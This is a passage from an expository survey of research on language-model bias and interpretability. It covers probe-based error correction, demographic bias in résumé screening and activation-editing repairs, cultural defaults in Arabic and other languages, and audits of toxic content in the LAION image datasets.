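Goodfire's 58% and Roy and colleagues' 0% do not necessarily conflict, because the two studies used their probes for different purposes and counted different things as success.

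Roy and colleagues added the same direction to the activations for every question. A single direction, averaged over hundreds of unrelated questions, cannot supply the specific answer to each one, such as "Canberra" for the capital of Australia and "1815" for the date of a battle. At best it could make the model draw more on what it has already learned, or make it less willing to answer. That may be why steering helped LLaMA-7B, which was tested on questions about common misconceptions. A model may well have learned both the myth and the truth about such a subject, and steering can shift it from one to the other, but it cannot supply the answer to a trivia question that the model never learned.

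Goodfire's probes flagged claims without changing any activations. Gemma then processed each flagged claim again as text, with a prompt indicating that something might be wrong. This second pass let the model use knowledge that it had not used the first time, and it did this repeatedly during training.

The studies also scored withdrawals differently. Goodfire counted a correct withdrawal as a success, and more than half of its successes were withdrawals. Roy and colleagues counted only right answers. If steering had made a model reply "I don't know" to every question it used to get wrong, their correction rate would still have been 0%. Anthropic's experiment on the Karpathy question would have failed by the same standard, because suppressing the features made Haiku decline to answer rather than name a real paper.

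Another cause of the disagreement over detection is the length of the answers. A trivia answer is only a few tokens long, so low probabilities usually reflect uncertainty about the fact. In a long answer, they may also reflect uncertainty about how to phrase a sentence, which has little to do with whether the sentence is true. Obeso and colleagues tested both kinds of answer, using the entropy of the token probabilities as one measure of uncertainty.

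| Answers | Model | AUROC of entropy | AUROC of simple probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Long | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Short trivia | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Short trivia | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Entropy outperformed the probe only on short answers from the smaller model. Answer length can't fully explain this, since the probe did better on the larger model's short answers too. The amount of training data probably also matters. Obeso and colleagues trained these probes on about 25,000 labeled answers, while Roy and colleagues had 500 per model. GPT-2 Small got only 13% of its questions right, which left its probe about 66 correct answers to learn from.

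Of the false claims that the monitor caught, Gemma withdrew 36% and corrected only 22%, even after training. A model can withdraw a claim without having the right answer, but correcting it requires a fact that may not be in its weights and would then have to come from outside. Roy and colleagues suggest reading the probe before the model writes its first word and starting a search if the score is high. Output confidence cannot trigger a search this early, because it is not available until the model has begun to answer. In their tests, however, the early probe signal was weak, with an AUROC of at most 0.66.

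## Demographic bias and open weights: hiring decisions

Removing bias from a hiring decision should be easier for a model than correcting a false date. It only has to disregard information such as the applicant's race or gender, whereas it cannot correct a date without having learned the right one. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that changing the activations of open-weight models removed bias far more reliably than telling the models not to discriminate.

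### Identical résumés under different names

Economists test human employers for bias by sending them matching applications under different names. When Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan did this in the early 2000s, white-sounding names such as Emily and Greg brought 50% more callbacks than names such as Lakisha and Jamal.

Karvonen and Marks did much the same with language models. They took 111 real information technology résumés and gave each one names and pronouns that signaled a Black or white man or woman. The model, acting as a screening agent, answered yes or no to whether the company should interview the candidate. Because the qualifications were identical, a consistent difference in interview rates had to come from the names and pronouns.

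The bare version of the prompt contained little besides the résumé. The realistic version added the name of a company, mostly Meta or General Motors, and text about its culture from its careers page. It sometimes also included the job's location. Some prompts also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, which ranged from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to three paragraphs on fair hiring.

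The researchers tested three closed models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four open-weight models (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 2 27B, and the 12B and 27B versions of Gemma 3). In some tests, they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet. The developers of these models have since released newer ones.

### The effect of realistic details

With the bare prompt, the gap between Black and white candidates averaged 2 percentage points or less in every model. Adding Meta's details raised it to 7–9 points in the closed models and 2–12 points in the open ones. In all seven, the gap favored Black candidates. The models also tended to favor women, usually by a smaller margin.

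No instruction worked reliably. When the models were told that favoring historically disadvantaged groups also counts as discrimination, Mistral's gap was 4 points, compared with 13 to 15 under the other three instructions. But Gemini's gap under the same instruction was 11 points, twice as large as when it was told to check for hidden assumptions. An employer would have to test each instruction with its own model and prompt.

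When the closed models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, the average gap fell to 4 points or less. It rose again to between 5 and 8 points when the prompt added the top-10% rule.

The researchers checked the reasoning in more than 1,000 responses, using keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o, and found no case in which race or gender was part of the explanation. They looked especially closely at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the name. In one pair, it accepted "Tamika Williams" because skills from a military career were transferable, and rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because of that military background. Either explanation looks reasonable by itself. The researchers detected the bias only by comparing answers, as Anthropic did with the influence of hints in its tests.

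### Removing race and gender from the activations

Karvonen and Marks then tried to make the open models disregard race and gender. For race, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on short invented scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending, in versions about Black and white people. Average the activations for each group, separately at each layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its usual spread, and scale the result to a length of 1. This gives a direction, u, that tracks race.
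3. Find each group's average position along u and take the midpoint, b.
4. While the model reads a résumé, replace its activations h with

h′ = h − (h · u − b) u

The product h · u is the position of h along the direction. The formula replaces that component with the neutral midpoint. Gender has its own direction, and the software makes both changes at every layer for every token.

Suppose a model had only two activations, which averaged (6, 8) for white people and (3, 4) for Black people. Leaving out the division in step 2, the difference is (3, 4) and u is (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie at positions 10 and 5, so b is 7.5. If a résumé with a white-sounding name gives h = (10, 5), its position is 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 10, and

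h′ = (10, 5) − (10 − 7.5) × (0.6, 0.8) = (8.5, 3)

If the same résumé with a Black-sounding name gives (7, 1), its position is 5, and the formula turns it into (8.5, 3) as well. The rest of the model then receives the same values for both versions. With real names the match is only approximate, because they also differ in ways that one direction doesn't capture.

In early trials, the researchers set the position to zero instead of the midpoint, which damaged the Gemma 3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers. In the example, zero is far from both groups' averages, so the later layers would receive activations unlike any they normally process.

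### Results of the repair

The table shows interview rates with Meta's details, averaged over the four instructions, and scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style test of knowledge.

| Model | White candidates, before → after | Black candidates, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9% → 33.2% | 45.5% → 32.7% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 78.5% → 79.5% | 80.7% → 79.1% | 75.7% → 75.2% |
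| Gemma 3 27B | 81.2% → 86.5% | 85.1% → 86.9% | 77.3% → 76.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48.3% → 66.9% | 58.6% → 67.1% | 73.2% → 69.5% |

The average gap fell below 1 point in all four models, but the underlying interview rates changed in different ways. Mistral selected fewer Black candidates for interviews and about as many white candidates as before, while Gemma 3 12B selected more of both. Removing a bias in favor of Black candidates cannot explain why their interview rate in Gemma rose by more than 8 points, so the edit must also have made the model more likely to accept candidates in general. With General Motors' details, the top-10% rule and the longest instruction, Gemma accepted 56% of candidates before the edit and 80% after it.

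The averages also hide some remaining gaps. After the repair, Mistral favored white candidates by 3.2 points under one instruction and Black candidates by 1.8 points under another, which partly cancel out in the average. Gemma 3 12B favored women by 5.4 points under the hidden-assumptions instruction, up from 3.6 before the repair. Some of this may be chance, since 5.4 points is only 12 decisions out of 222.

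The repair did reduce bias from a signal that was not used to build it. The researchers removed names from the résumés and added membership of a college alumni group, either at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or at Georgetown or Emory. Before the repair, Mistral favored the Howard and Morehouse candidates by 7.6 points on average, a bias that an employer who only removed names would have missed. After the repair, it favored the Georgetown and Emory candidates by 1 point.

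Outsiders can repeat the whole experiment because the weights, code and data are public. They could measure the bias in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini but could not apply the repair to those models, so an employer who uses them through an API has to rely on instructions in the prompt.

The researchers did not test whether ordinary retraining would work as well, as they acknowledged in *Race and Gender Bias as an Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought*, a discussion of the study on the forum LessWrong. They also accepted a reader's objection that their "realistic" prompts barely described the job. They did not measure whether the repaired models chose better candidates, and MMLU does not test this.

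An edit can change a model's output without erasing the trait from its activations. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested a simple edit on Llama 2 7B, adding a direction to switch the gender in its output. After the edit, newly trained probes identified the original gender 99% of the time, up from 78% before. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes a test for such hidden bias in credit decisions. Researchers push the activations from one group toward the other, then do the reverse, and compare how many decisions flip. If one push flips many more decisions than the other, the model may be biased even though its ordinary decisions look equal.

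### The source of the bias

Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about diversity had skewed the decisions. They deleted those passages and tested the closed models again, but the gaps stayed about the same size. Their repair shows that the models use race and gender, but it does not explain how the models learned to favor one group.

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, examined whether hiring bias comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They had 29 models choose between pairs of candidates for 177 occupations, with each candidate's race, gender and disability status stated in the résumé. The finished assistants, which included GPT-5, selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones. They selected disabled candidates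 6% less often than others.

For ten of the assistants, the researchers could also test the open-weight version that preceded this later training. The training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. But the earlier models responded only weakly to anything in the résumés, including qualifications, whose influence grew by 235% to 352%. Part of the increase in bias therefore comes from models becoming more responsive to résumés in general. The advantages for women and Black candidates grew more than the influence of qualifications did, while the disability penalty grew less.

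One of the model families, Olmo 3, also has open training data. In the safety portion of its later training examples, text advocating equality was 34% less common for disability than for gender and 40% less common than for race. This could help explain why disabled candidates did not gain the same advantage. Wang and colleagues did not retrain Olmo on a more balanced set, so the imbalance is a plausible but unconfirmed cause.

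Other audits show that the direction of bias depends on the model and the method. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models and found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only one from 2023, favored white candidates by 2.1 points and men by 1.9. The newer models either showed no racial gap or favored Black candidates by up to 3 points. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* summarizes an experiment with five leading models in which women did better but Black men did worse. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* describes a test of models that rank résumés by similarity to a job description. These models favored men's names in 14 of 27 comparisons and women's in only 3.

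Some of these differences may come from the tests themselves. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an audit in which the order of the candidates affected the choice about as much as their demographic traits did. Wang and colleagues randomized the order for this reason.

Karvonen and Marks's edit would not target a penalty for disability, because they estimated directions only for race, treated as Black or white, and gender, treated as male or female. Nobody would find a disability penalty without testing for it. The edit would not cover caste either. *Can AI Judge You?* reports that studies of Indian candidates disagree about caste bias. One found that models shortlist dominant-caste names more often, and another found no significant effect.

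### A weaker result in medicine

In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) tried a similar repair on two small Gemma 2 models that processed hospital records. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, most of which are inactive at any moment. The feature that best predicted that a patient was Black activated on the words "African American", but also on mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and prison.

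When the researchers strengthened this feature, the share of patients the model classified as at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger. Race never appeared as a factor in the models' written reasoning.

Removing the feature helped on a simple task. When asked to invent a patient who abuses cocaine, the smaller model made the patient Black 88% of the time. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and removing the feature reduced it to 46%.

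The instruction did better on more realistic tasks. The researchers gave the models the same patient notes or pain cases with the race changed, then compared how strongly the models leaned toward "yes" when asked about a diagnosis or pain medication. Removing a set of race-related features had no effect on the racial gap in three of five tests and reduced it only slightly in the other two. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four tests but overcorrected in the fifth, which was about cocaine abuse.

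Differences between the two studies might explain the contrast with hiring. Ahsan and Wallace set the features to zero, mainly at one middle layer, while Karvonen and Marks moved activations to a midpoint at every layer. Medical notes may also mix race with symptoms and diagnoses more thoroughly than résumés mix it with job skills. An earlier paper, *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025), gives this some support. It found that the models studied represented gender in a few middle layers but spread race more widely.

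### Equal rates and other standards of fairness

Equal interview rates are an obvious standard when résumés are identical, but they are harder to justify for real applicants, whose qualifications differ. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. A perfect screener would interview 60% of the men and 40% of the women. Interviewing 50% of each would mean rejecting 10 qualified men and interviewing 10 unqualified women. An employer can aim for equal rates or for giving every qualified person the same chance, but in this case it cannot achieve both without also interviewing unqualified people.

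Equal interview rates also don't show whether the overall rate is right. Mistral met the standard by selecting fewer Black candidates for interviews, and Gemma 3 12B met it by selecting more candidates of both races. To judge whether either change was an improvement, someone would need to know which candidates could do the job.

In medicine, ignoring race everywhere could harm patients. Uterine fibroids are more common among Black women, for example, so Ahsan and Wallace wanted the model to disregard race only where it was irrelevant to the task. Disability raises a similar difficulty because, as Wang and colleagues point out, American law requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for disabled workers, not just to treat everyone identically. A model that could not represent disability might count a gap in employment caused by illness against the candidate. People still have to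 choose the standard that access to the weights allows them to enforce.

### Users' names in ChatGPT

Most people ask a chatbot for help with their own résumé rather than to judge someone else's. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel et al., 2024), an OpenAI study, examined whether ChatGPT answers people differently because of their names. ChatGPT can store a user's name in its Memory feature, and at the time it had access to the name in about 15% of chats.

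The researchers collected 1.1 million opening messages from real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and generated new answers as if the user had a different name. GPT-4o then looked at pairs of answers, without knowing which name went with which, and judged whether giving one to a man and the other to a woman would reinforce a harmful stereotype. Since answers vary by chance, the researchers subtracted the rate of pairs that went against the stereotype:

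net rate = stereotyped pairs − reversed pairs

If 3% of pairs fit a stereotype and 2% reversed it, the net rate would be 1%.

On a random sample of messages, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% in the models tested. It was highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% and every newer model stayed below 1%. Answer quality did not differ significantly by gender or race. GPT-4o's judgments agreed well with those of human raters on gender, less well on race, and poorly on comparisons between Hispanic and white names.

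Eloundou and colleagues also tested versions of four models from before reinforcement learning, the last stage of their training. Harmful gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times as common in those versions as in the final models. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that later training amplifies bias in hiring, because a model can learn to avoid stereotyped stories and advice while also learning to favor women in a hiring decision.

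Only OpenAI could have done this study in full, because only it had the private conversations and the unfinished versions of its models. Outsiders can approximate the test with OpenAI's published instructions for using its API and public collections of chat messages. The API could not fully reproduce Memory, but researchers can instead supply the name as a custom instruction, a note that users write about themselves. When OpenAI compared the two methods on GPT-4o mini, stereotype rates were roughly twice as high with Memory, so an outside test would probably underestimate the problem.

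## Cultural bias: Arab and Western defaults in language models

Identical résumés should get identical decisions, so researchers can detect bias by comparing the decisions. Cultural bias is harder to define because the same question can have different right answers. Someone in Cairo who asks in Arabic for a dinner recipe may want an Egyptian dish, while someone in Toronto who asks in the same words may not. A researcher has to decide which answer would have suited the user before calling an answer biased.

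Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Having Beer after Prayer?*, avoided part of this problem by including prompts whose context calls for an Arab answer. Their test set, CAMeL, has 628 Arabic prompts taken from posts on X, each with a blank for a person's name, dish, drink, city or similar item. In 250 of them, only an Arab item makes sense, as in a post about cooking an Arab meal. The other 378 are neutral, such as a complaint about an awful meal. The researchers collected 20,368 Arab and Western items to fill the blanks. They accept that the neutral prompts have no single right answer, since Arabic speakers who live outside the Arab world may prefer the local culture.

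### How CAMeL measures a default

For each prompt, the researchers compare Arab items with Western ones and count how often the model gives the Western item the higher probability:

score = pairs in which the Western item is more probable / all pairs

Suppose a prompt calls for an Arab dish, and a model gives kibbeh a probability of 3%, makloube 1%, lasagna 2% and apple pie 0.5%. The Western dish is more probable than the Arab one in one of the four pairs, lasagna and makloube, so the score is 25%. A model that adapted perfectly to the context would score 0% on such prompts. Like the test with the camper's sweater, this one requires token probabilities.

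Most models scored between 40% and 60% on the prompts that called for an Arab item, about the same as on the neutral ones. Naous and colleagues interpret this as a preference for Western items. But a model with no preference would score 50%, so the result mainly shows that the context made little difference. This was true even of models trained only on Arabic text. Putting a few Arab examples before the prompt lowered the score for most models, while adding only the label "Arab" had little effect.

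The text the models generated is clearer evidence of bias. Some completions suggested alcohol after a prompt that mentioned Islamic prayer. When the researchers asked for stories about characters with Arab or Western names, "poor" was more common in the stories about Arab characters and "wealthy" in those about Western characters. Anyone can repeat the story test without token probabilities. The 16 models in the study included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old.

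### Causes in the training text and in Arabic itself

To look for a cause, Naous and colleagues trained simple word-counting models on six collections of Arabic text and gave them the same test. Wikipedia produced the most Western results, followed by international news and general web text, while local news and posts on X produced the least Western. Many Arabic Wikipedia articles cover Western subjects, and some Arabic web pages are probably machine translations from English. The choice of training text is therefore a plausible cause, though the researchers did not retrain a large model on a different mixture.

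Two years later, in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) found that the Arabic language also contributes to the bias. They expanded the collection to 58,086 items, translated everything into English, and had models pick out the Arab or Western item in matching passages. The table shows how often Llama 3.3 70B succeeded.

| Items | Arab, in Arabic | Western, in Arabic | Arab, in English | Western, in English |
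|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.7% | 95.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| Women's names | 63.4% | 77.4% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Sports clubs | 68.6% | 79.0% | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| Food | 84.1% | 84.7% | 95.8% | 98.2% |

Llama recognized almost all the Arab places in English, so unfamiliarity with them cannot explain its errors in Arabic. But this task measures recognition, and a model that recognizes an Arab dish may still suggest a Western one. *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (2025), a review of the field, points out that Naous and Xu give examples of cultural bias but never define it concretely.

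Researchers examined how often each Arab item appears in mC4, a large public collection of web text. Models did poorly on some items that appear fewer than ten times, as one would expect, but also on those that appear more than a million times. They did best on items that appear roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times.

Many of the most frequent items are also ordinary words. The Arabic word "makloube" names a dish but also means "flipped", whereas "lasagna" in Arabic script means only lasagna. The largest models barely reached 70% accuracy on common Arab place names with a second meaning, while most models reached nearly 90% on names without one. Other languages that use Arabic script add to the confusion. The name of the Moroccan town Ouazzane, for example, looks like the Persian word for "weight".

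The tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, can make this worse. It tends to give a frequent word a single token, so the model receives the same token for the dish and the adjective and has to use context to tell them apart. Accuracy was lowest on names that formed a single token, and models with very large Arabic vocabularies did worse on these names than models with medium-sized vocabularies.

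These three causes are hard to separate because common words tend to have several uses and, being common, get their own tokens. Naous and Xu compared existing models, which differ in many ways besides their tokenizers. Isolating the tokenizer's effect would require training models that differ only in how they split text.

Studying each cause also requires a different kind of access. An outsider can find double meanings with a dictionary and test their effect through an API. To check how a model splits a name, researchers need its tokenizer, which they had for the open models they studied. To count how often a name appeared in training, they need the training data. The developers of the leading multilingual models had not published theirs, so the counts from mC4 are only estimates. Li, Goel and colleagues could use the real data in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining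 Corpora* (2024) because they studied OLMo-7B, a fully open model. They asked it about food and clothing in 110 cultures and found that it favored items with extremely high counts in its training data, whichever culture the prompt named.

### Local knowledge that a model does not use

A model may fail to give a local answer that it has learned. When asked in Japanese what color a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answered "orange". When asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered "green", which is the usual color there. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) measured this difference in seven models, using questions about names, cities and customs in Bangladesh, France, Russia, Turkey and the United States. It did not test Arabic.

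Each question had an American answer and a local one. The researchers compared how often a model chose the local answer when asked in English, after a sentence such as "I live in Turkey", and when asked in the local language with no country named. The two rates usually differed by more than 10 percentage points. The difference was 35 points for Gemma 2 9B and 22 for the larger Gemma 2 27B. Adding a single local word, such as "baklava" or "lira", at the start of the prompt removed much of the difference.

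Failing to give the local answer is not always a fault. When no country was named, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the questions about which city the user probably lived in, which may be the best response when the user has given no clue except a language.

Newer models still have a similar gap. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, gave models conversations with clues to the user's country, such as a local shop or a phone number, followed by a question about a temperature, distance or price. Most countries have official standards for units, so the right answer is clear. With one clue, the best models in each family identified the country about 80% of the time, and with two they almost always did, but they chose the right units less often. Instructing the models to work out the user's country before answering closed most of the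 gap in the larger ones. API customers can add that instruction.

The same experiment shows why "the Western default" is too simple a description. When models guessed a country without any clues, they most often chose the United States, yet they usually answered in metric units.

### Defaults in the models of 2026

Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, tested 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. They asked 44 questions in 12 languages without naming a country, such as what the legal drinking age is. Since Indonesia and the United States both set it at 21, an answer of 21 in Indonesian proves nothing. The researchers therefore subtracted the share of American answers that such coincidences would produce. Averaged across models, the result for languages other than English was

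0.50 − 0.26 = 0.24

Grok 4 had the largest excess, 0.42, and Falcon 3 had almost none. However, the measure counts any answer that includes the American fact, even if the local one comes first. In 17.5% of responses, the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one, which does the user little harm. In 6.5%, it gave only the American answer where that was wrong. For example, when asked in French about the signing of "the constitution", a model gave the date for the American one.

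Open weights let the researchers compare models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. This training increased the American excess in every model family they compared. It also made models list more answers per question, and the two increases were strongly correlated (0.95). Much of the added bias may therefore come from longer lists that include the United States.

Arabic was not among the 12 languages, and the 2026 results for Arabic are less direct. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) used a language model to rate answers for cultural appropriateness, apparently out of 5. In Arabic, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 4.87 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 3.13. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026) reused CAMeL's 378 neutral prompts to test a method in which AI agents debate an answer before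 giving it. GPT-5 judged 366 of GPT-4o's resulting answers unbiased, and GLM4 judged 376 unbiased. The method needs no access to the model's weights, but results on neutral prompts don't show whether it produces an Arab answer when the context calls for one.

### Steering a model toward a culture

Veselovsky and colleagues added a direction for a culture to a model's activations, whereas Karvonen and Marks removed directions for race and gender. Like Roy and colleagues, they calculated the direction as a difference between two averages, in this case the average activations for questions with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". They added it at one layer while Gemma 2 9B answered questions that named no country. The table shows how often the model chose the right culture's answer from five options, where guessing would give 20%.

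| Culture | No country named | Steered | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 41.8% | 71.9% | 86.3% |
| France | 23.3% | 30.8% | 86.0% |
| Russia | 28.6% | 54.2% | 91.4% |
| Turkey | 28.5% | 52.6% | 84.1% |
| United States | 21.9% | 59.6% | 84.8% |

Several of the options were not American, so the steering must do more than push the model away from American answers. It also carried over between subjects. In the two-option test, a direction derived only from questions about names raised the share of local answers about cities from 43% to 67%. The model had usually learned the right answer here (last column), which may explain why steering worked on these questions but not on Roy and colleagues' trivia questions.

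Naming the country worked better than steering in every row and requires no access to the weights. Steering might still be useful if it produced better writing. Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Ahsan and Wallace used on medical models. They identified features that distinguish 22 countries, then strengthened one country's features while the model wrote. Without steering or a named country, 60% of Gemma 2 9B's responses most resembled the researchers' profiles of the United States or the United Kingdom.

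Two AI judges compared steered texts with texts from prompts that named the country. They found the steered text more faithful to the culture in 48% of comparisons and less faithful in 24%. But for Egypt, the only Arab country in the study, steering won 5 comparisons, tied 9 and lost 11. When the researchers both steered the model and named Egypt in the prompt, the resulting texts won 13 comparisons, tied 7 and lost 5 against texts from prompts that only named it. The researchers could not explain why Egypt needed both.

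### Replacing a default with a stereotype

Steering toward "Egyptian culture" could simply add pyramids and camels to every story. Khanuja and colleagues warn that too much steering could produce caricatures. They did not measure stereotyping, but they found that steered texts contained rarer cultural details. This is some evidence against cliché, although an unusual custom can also be part of a caricature. About half of the statements they used to build the country profiles came from GPT-4.1, so the profiles may include that model's stereotypes.

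Veselovsky and colleagues measured stereotyping directly by having Gemma write stories, recipes and other short texts. GPT-4o then compared the texts in pairs, judging which relied more on clichés about a culture and which represented it more faithfully. Higher scores mean more stereotyping or greater faithfulness, depending on the measure.

| Language | Stereotyping, no country named | Stereotyping, steered | Stereotyping, country named | Faithfulness, steered | Faithfulness, country named |
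|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.011 | 0.114 | 0.125 | 0.456 | 0.183 |
| Russian | 0.008 | 0.089 | 0.158 | 0.250 | 0.206 |
| French | 0.006 | 0.267 | 0.192 | 0.306 | 0.169 |
| English | 0.008 | 0.156 | 0.403 | 0.164 | 0.147 |
| Turkish | 0.003 | 0.103 | 0.222 | 0.200 | 0.267 |

Steered texts were less stereotyped than texts from prompts that named the country, except in French. The margins of error are wide, and the difference clearly exceeds them only in English. Both methods produced far more stereotyping than a prompt that named no country, partly because a story with no cultural detail has little room for cliché. The objection is therefore partly right, since steering adds stereotypes to the model's default output, though probably fewer than naming the country does.

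Steering can also produce details from the wrong culture. In published examples, the direction for Turkey produced a Syrian dip and a dance from the Levant, the one for Bangladesh a dance from southern India, and the one for Russia a Ukrainian soup. As a judge, GPT-4o may miss such errors or be prone to the same clichés, and the researchers recommend a study with people from the cultures concerned. *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (2026) relied partly on human judgment, comparing cultural details in AI-written stories with a list of known stereotypes that people from each region had rated for offensiveness.

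*StereoTales* (2026) found that models' harmful associations change with the language of the prompt and tend to follow the stereotypes of the region where that language is spoken. A model that adapts more closely to its users, even accurately, may therefore also repeat more of their society's prejudices against minorities.

"Arab" is a broad label. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* treats different answers about alcohol as appropriate for different countries, from strict prohibition in Saudi Arabia and Libya to fairly liberal norms in Lebanon. It treats couples holding hands in public as inadvisable in Egypt and Syria but acceptable in Lebanon and Tunisian cities. CAMeL labels its items only as Arab or Western, so a model could get a perfect score and still give a Lebanese user an answer that suits Saudi Arabia.

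## Toxic training data: the audits of LAION-5B

Many developers of image generators, like those of the leading multilingual models, keep their training data secret. The best-known exception is LAION-5B, a public list of 5.85 billion links to captioned images on the web, which the German nonprofit LAION released in 2022. Outsiders searched LAION's lists and found pornography, racist captions and, in 2023, images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the list and later published a cleaned version, but this did not change the models already trained on the old one.

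### How LAION built the list

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) built LAION-5B from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They collected images with alt text, the description a web page supplies for blind readers and search engines. Alt text is often missing, wrong or stuffed with keywords, so they needed an automatic way to discard bad captions.

They used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns an image and a text into two lists of numbers, a and b. If the text fits the image, the lists point in similar directions, which the researchers measured by

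similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. LAION-5B's creators dropped English image-text pairs that scored below 0.28 and all other pairs below 0.26, which removed about 90% of some 50 billion images.

This filter tests whether a caption matches its image, so an accurately described pornographic picture passes. A separate classifier scored each image from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be unsafe and flagged about 3%. Schuhmann and colleagues tried to remove illegal images but kept those that were only offensive, with their scores, so that users could decide what to exclude. They strongly recommended using the list only for academic research.

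Developers of commercial products used LAION-5B anyway. Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights anyone can download, was trained on parts of it. Google confirmed using LAION data for the first version of its Imagen generator, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024).

### Searching LAION-400M in 2021

The first audit examined an earlier list, LAION-400M, which had 414 million pairs and its own search page. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, searched it for ordinary words such as "Asian", "aunty" and "Latina". The results included images from pornographic websites, some of them showing sexual violence.

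Search results depend on the search software as well as the data, so the researchers also examined captions. They selected those containing one of three words and counted how many had any of seven terms, including "porn", "sex" and "hot", in their text or link.

| Word in caption | Captions | With a listed term | Share of those that LAION had marked unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 34.1% | 1.4% |
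| Nun | 16,766 | 16.5% | 9.9% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28.2% | 8.6% |

Birhane and colleagues took the low figures in the last column as a sign that LAION's safety labels were unreliable. But the count is crude. If it matched parts of words, "hot" would also have caught "photo" and "hotel", which are common in image links, and LAION would have been right not to flag many of those images. The search results are stronger evidence because the researchers looked at the pictures.

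They also showed how the CLIP filter could favor a demeaning caption. A photograph of the astronaut Eileen Collins scored 0.28 with a caption that called her an astronaut and 0.31 with one that called her a smiling housewife. LAION-400M's cutoff was 0.3, so the filter would have kept only the second caption. The researchers wrote both captions, so the example doesn't show how often this happened on real pages.

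LAION estimated that it could add a billion pairs for $5,000. Cleaning them would cost far more and require people to look at disturbing images. The researchers reported nausea and headaches from the work. They thought such lists might be acceptable under a restrictive research licence, but also credited LAION with giving outsiders a first look at the kind of data that large companies keep private. The following year LAION released a list 14 times as long.

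### Did hateful captions increase with size?

Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, compared captions from LAION-400M with captions from the English part of LAION-5B. They sampled 3.2 million from the smaller list and 12.8 million from the larger one. A language classifier estimated the probability that each caption was hateful, aggressive or targeted at particular people, and the researchers calculated

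rate = 100 × captions with a probability above 0.5 / all captions sampled

The rate was 0.298% in the smaller list and 0.344% in the larger, an increase of 15%. The abstract's more cautious figure of "nearly 12%" is the increase from the top of the smaller list's margin of error to the bottom of the larger list's. The difference between the two rates is only about 46 captions in every 100,000, but across two billion pairs that is close to a million captions.

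LAION had also loosened its CLIP cutoff for English pairs from 0.30 to 0.28, which the researchers mention as a possible explanation, so the length of the list may not be the cause. Anyone could test this by applying the stricter cutoff to the larger list and counting again, since LAION published the similarity score of every pair.

The classifier is another source of doubt. It assigned a 90% probability of being hateful to a headline claiming that President Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants, which some readers would call partisan rather than hateful. Such errors affect the measured rates more than the comparison between the two lists, because the researchers used the same classifier on both.

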